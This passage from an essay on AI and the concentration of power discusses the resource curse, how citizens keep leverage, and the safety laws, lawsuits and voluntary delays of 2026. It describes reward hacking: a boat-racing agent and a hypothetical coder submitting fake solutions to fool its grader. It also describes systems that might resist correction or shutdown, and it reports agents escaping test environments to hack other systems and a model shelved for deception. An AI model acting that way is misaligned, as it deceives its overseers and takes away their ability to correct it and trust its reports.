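In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. They objected that oil countries should be compared with countries without oil, which had become democratic faster. Until about 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. Since then, those without it have become democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often as those producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over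 their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) says there is robust evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power.

Even the more recent pattern may be regional. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that it comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia became democratic at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner also see survivorship bias in the small Gulf states. Presumably a tiny emirate without oil was less likely to survive as a separate country, so there are few such states to compare with the ones that had oil. They think oil may even have helped new democracies last outside the region.

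Oil money probably helps some autocrats keep power, especially when the government controls it. There is much less evidence that new wealth turns an established democracy into a dictatorship. Norway, Canada and the United States all produced a lot of oil and stayed democratic. Drago and Laine accept this about Norway, which had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They suggest watching how much of a government's income comes from company taxes, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022. But Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, so a high share does not by itself mean a government will neglect its people.

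The comparison with oil states may also make AI look safer than it is. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and its rulers know that the oil may run out. When Indonesians and Mexicans won democracy, their governments could not run the country without their citizens. There is no precedent yet for a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their obedience.

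### Votes, oversight, competition and shares

People do not automatically lose their rights when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet most rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote. Established democracies are also fairly durable. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that began backsliding survived more often than they broke down, and that economic development helped them survive. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low. But a study that von Knebel cites found that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start sliding towards autocracy. The studies probably differ in how large a decline must be before they count it.

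Most rich democracies of the past century got rich through their people's work, so their record can't show how well democracy would last if machines produced the wealth. Pensioners are also limited evidence that people can keep political influence without working, since they have working children, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. People seem likely to keep the vote for some time after their labour is no longer needed, but it would be rash to assume that they would keep it indefinitely.

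The second reply is that people will still have work that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, including deciding what it should do and checking the results. If companies could not operate without these workers, they could still stop production. But if a company replaced 5,000 employees with AI and 50 overseers, it could easily afford to pay the 50 so well that they had no reason to use their leverage for anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could follow what AI systems were doing once the work became fast and complex enough. Laws could still require humans to make some decisions, for example in courts and armies, but companies and rival countries could gain more by evading these laws as AI became cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

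Competition among AI companies could spread the gains by driving down prices. Suppose a country's income averages $70,000 per household, with almost every household earning $50,000 and a few owners taking the rest. AI then cuts all prices by 80%. The country's income in dollars stays the same, but an ordinary household's income falls to $15,000. That buys what $75,000 used to, so the household is 50% better off. But ordinary households' share of the country's income has dropped from 71% to 21%, and businesses have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Many people might accept it, but only if they could be sure of getting the $15,000, because low prices don't help someone with no income.

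Wide ownership of capital could supply that income. Norway's public fund invests the country's oil money and is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 4% annual return would pay each Norwegian about $12,000 a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI itself as a commons, something people hold and govern together.

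Ownership may not be enough to keep power, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose income. But ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and a small shareholder with no other leverage would have to trust the government to keep enforcing it.

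Wide ownership is the reply that most needs early action. Giving everyone a stake in AI would cost its present owners something, and voters and workers can put more pressure on those owners now than after losing their jobs. Limits on automated police and armies also have to come early, because a government that already had obedient machines could ignore a court order to give them up. Rules requiring human oversight are easier to pass before companies have reorganised to work without it. Voters can use elections and competition law now, but both would be harder to defend once a few companies or officials controlled most of the income and force. Norway's experience supports acting early, since its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived.

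### Systems that may have goals of their own

O'Neill and colleagues list the ability to make decisions among the features that make AI transformative. An AI system that acts with little supervision may behave as if it had goals, and its developers cannot simply write those goals into it. An electricity grid can fail, and its power stations can pollute the air, but it has no goals and will not try to stop an engineer from repairing it.

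In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, the system attempts many tasks and a person or program grades each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that it is more likely to repeat what scored well. This works as long as the grades reflect what the developers want. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

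More capable systems can exploit weaknesses in how useful work is graded. Suppose two versions of a programming system each attempt 100 tasks and solve 90. The first reports that it failed the other ten. The second submits ten fake solutions, and the grader accepts four of them. The second version scores 94 and the first 90, so training favours faking. Better grading would reduce the problem, but it would also favour fakes that are harder to detect.

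An AI system trained to earn high scores from a grader might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to raise its score in any way it can. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader can recognise good work. The difference becomes dangerous if the system can deceive the people checking it or take control of the grading. A system that had learned to seek high scores might then resist being corrected or switched off, because either would lower its score.

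Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". He added that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and that these patterns could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. In the passage, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

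*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is a useful criticism of such fears ("x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). Grace argues that a system can pursue a goal without putting it above everything else. An AI that tries to make the supermarket chain Walmart profitable could study competitors and plan ahead without ever considering how to manipulate everyone's brains. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid systems that pursue a goal fanatically. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI.

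Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous. People's values differ, and nobody considers that a catastrophe in itself. She suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it learns faces. An AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing a face from memory may.

The comparison with faces works best for a system that learns by copying good examples. A system that learns from scores learns to do whatever the grader approves, including fakes that fool the grader. Grace accepts that her argument would fail for a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything. She also imagined a future in which most customers wanted systems that answer questions and few wanted systems that act in the world, but companies have since put much effort into selling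 AI agents. Her point about customers is still a good one, although they can only reject misbehaviour they notice.

Grace adds that most people with very bad intentions behave tolerably because they need jobs and customers and want to stay out of prison. She thinks these incentives would probably work less well on more capable AI. A system that needed nothing from people would have as little reason to cooperate with them as an owner who no longer needed workers.

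### Mistakes too large to learn from

An AI system with no bad goals of its own could still do enormous harm by perfectly obeying a dictator or a doomsday cult, as Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. In his view, how much power AI confers matters more than whether a person or the AI itself is in control.

People have made many technologies safer by investigating accidents. After a plane crash, for example, engineers find the cause and change the design. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought the only real safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". People will sometimes decide wrongly, so this approach works only if they survive their mistakes.

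Suppose a new kind of aircraft has 20 hidden flaws, and engineers discover each one only when it causes a crash that kills 100 people. After 2,000 deaths, the aircraft is safe. Now suppose a more powerful technology also has 20 hidden flaws, and one of them would kill nearly everyone. People who learn only from accidents will trigger that flaw sooner or later. Fixing other flaws first will save them only if it teaches them enough to find the deadly one in advance.

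Nielsen defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But scientists once accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far deadlier, and some researchers fear that a similar change could work on smallpox. Nielsen expects people to discover such recipes eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and he thinks AI far more capable than people would make this happen sooner.

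He admits that this expectation rests partly on intuition, and explains why a detailed argument is hard to give. If a person can describe a route to disaster, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, and anyone who found a convincing one would be wise not to publish it. These are good reasons for leaving out the detail, but they also make his forecast very hard to test. As an example of how badly experts can misjudge what is possible, he cites Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, and who said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

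Whether a discovery is catastrophic also depends on how people have prepared. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. So people could build defences against some dangers before the first accident. Nielsen also considers dangers that might defeat any defence, in which case the only protection would be not to develop the technology that leads to them.

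Most mistakes with AI can be corrected. A hospital can stop using a tool that fails to detect sepsis, and small failures may reveal the causes of larger ones. But some mistakes are permanent from the start. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, for example, its maker cannot recall every copy.

A gradual loss of leverage could be just as permanent as one caused by an accident. If voters discovered too late that elections no longer changed anything, strikes and protests might no longer put pressure on their government either. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to start measuring people's influence now, for instance by tracking labour's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

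## Are social and institutional pressures steering AI now?

People still have most of this leverage, and by December 2026 many were using it on the companies that build AI. Legislatures had passed safety laws, parents had sued over their children's deaths, and two leading laboratories had held models back. So far these pressures have mostly changed what companies disclose and when they release models, with less effect on how companies build AI or who profits from it.

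### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train frontier models, the most capable ones, using more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

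New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026, says developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

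California's law took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT, a much shorter delay than preceded the Factory Acts or the ban on leaded petrol. But the leading laboratories had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's requirement to publish one changed little. The state's power to fine a company for breaking its own framework may matter more, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise ignore its promises. The fines are small, however. A $1 million fine is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

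The European Union can do much more. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the same company, with $20 billion in turnover, would be $600 million.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest of these laws would not apply while a laboratory is still testing a model, when some of the most serious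 dangers could first appear. Nobody appears to have paid a fine under any of the four laws yet, and two of them have not taken effect.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). President Donald Trump instead got six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight.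 Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves the companies to police themselves, although it mentions possible future laws.

### Lawsuits and bad publicity

Character.AI runs an app that lets people talk to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A federal judge let most of her case go ahead in May 2025, including claims that the app was a defective product. Other families sued too. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases.

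Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. When it tried to sell its assets, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The company says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer.

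The restriction on minors is a fairly clear case of steering, since it changed who could use the product and how, and it followed a year of lawsuits and official criticism. The lawsuits' role in the bankruptcy is less clear, because the company also competed with much larger chatbot makers. OpenAI reacted faster in a similar case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.

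These families could name a victim, a product and a defendant. Lawsuits are much less useful against harms that have not happened yet or are too large for any company to pay for.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any court being involved. The company had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

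A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the decision made customers wait a few weeks. If the successor is more honest, they benefited from the wait. The cause of the decision is harder to establish. OpenAI was under scrutiny because its models had hacked outside systems, and Basu notes that the New York Times reported the next day that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. But an agent that deceives its users is also a bad product, and a company might withdraw one for purely commercial reasons. Outside scrutiny and commercial interest probably both played a part.

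### What voluntary delays achieve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026 and announced some first steps on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a federal law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development.

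Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

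The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

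Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a wait would postpone the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

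These figures all come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also leave out how a company uses the time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous AI model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This assessment is compatible with Lifland's estimate. A company that slows down alone is much like a student who quits Instagram while classmates stay on it. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks, and the world would gain very little time because its rivals would keep going.

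The mathematician Olle Häggström is a harsher critic. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raises the proposed speed to 85. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

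Anthropic's restraint was voluntary, but Amodei thinks it can put pressure on other companies through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Researchers can apply this kind of pressure because they are scarce. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees' leverage may not last, because their companies are trying to automate their work.

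### Lobbying, elections and expert witnesses

Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Such opposition can weaken legislation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After companies lobbied against it, the governor agreed to sign a version that capped those fines at $1 million.

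The industry also spends heavily on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This division within the industry gives the public a useful ally, as the division between coal and gas did.

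Some companies and politicians want Congress to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national standard would be simpler for companies and could in principle be stricter. But without a strong federal law to replace them, blocking the state laws would remove most of the AI regulation America has. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

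The industry can also influence how legislators understand AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach finds that participants used particular stories about AI's past and future to support some forms of regulation and to present others as "everything from infeasible to anti-American".

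Leach cites an earlier example from the legal scholar Ari Waldman. In more than fifteen Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020, industry executives presented privacy as users' control over their own data. A company can satisfy that definition by offering users a choice, without collecting less data. This resembles the epistemic capture that Sunstein worries about.

The witness list shows whom the senators heard, but it is weaker evidence of what they came to believe. The last of the six hearings featured former insiders who criticised the companies. Leach treats much talk of powerful AI as marketing, which now looks mistaken, but that does not affect the evidence about who testified.

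### The Pentagon and China

Anthropic asked the US Defense Department to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The label is normally meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

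The government can fairly say that it was elected to set military policy and Anthropic was not. But the limits the company wanted would have protected people from surveillance and from weapons that need no soldier to obey an order. The government used its power as a customer to punish Anthropic for asking for them, and other suppliers will have noticed. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, which would also be more democratic than leaving them to a contract.

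Rivalry with China discourages restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks that stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks the narrow lead is instead a reason to seek an agreement with China, because he expects that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, which America cannot get without one. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America is serious, and resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Whether his plan is better than Amodei's depends largely on how long alignment will take and how China would respond to a pause, both of which are unknown.

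### What the public wants

Americans have favoured stricter rules in every major poll on the subject. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% that it would regulate AI too much. A Gallup survey that spring found that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

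All three polls predate this year's hacking incidents. They also don't separate weak preferences from strong ones, a distinction Stigler draws, because answering a survey doesn't require people to give anything up. A senator can ignore the 80% without losing anything unless some of them vote on the issue, but can expect opposing advertisements after offending a $100 million fund. Even so, public opinion may help explain why 99 senators voted against blocking state laws. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing ahead of a shift in the balance of power in Washington.

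### Who has gained and lost income so far

The clearest financial winners are the owners of companies that supply AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, earned $65.3 billion in profit in one quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most of the domestic gains from rising share prices go to them.

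Users have gained too. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it. People in their survey wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month, and Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied that amount by 12 months and 82 million users. As with Facebook, such answers can overstate the benefit, but the use of AI has grown since the survey.

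Workers' losses are still small in total. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026, reports that companies attributed 208,000 American layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count could be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because of AI.

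The workers most affected by AI may be mostly young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment in this group had fallen by about 13% by mid-2025, relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms might explain part of the fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. The two studies are compatible if employers hire fewer beginners before they cut anyone's pay. Neither study covers the much more capable systems of 2026.

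Most of these gains and losses came from the technology and the market, with little pressure from anyone. Hollywood's screenwriters are an exception. They struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that protected about 11,500 writers. It bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI output to reduce their credit or pay. The studios could not make films for long without them. Customer service agents, who are easier to replace and seldom belong to a union, have won nothing similar.

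### How binding are the international agreements?

Chesterman finds international governance of AI fragmented and mostly non-binding. In 2024 the United Nations found that only seven states, all wealthy, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while more than a hundred had joined none. He also describes how quickly attention can shift away from safety. Britain held a summit on AI safety in 2023, but its 2025 successor was a summit on "AI action", which many participants compared to a trade show.

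After a summit with China in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. A channel for reporting incidents could help in a crisis even without a treaty, but neither country has accepted a limit that the other could check.

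Chesterman argues that the world usually builds new institutions only after a disaster, as it created the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He counts the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons, which took 13 years, as an exception. Thirteen years have also passed since a UN expert called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. DefenseScoop reports that nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set an October 2027 start date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, about a year before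 the experts' text is due.
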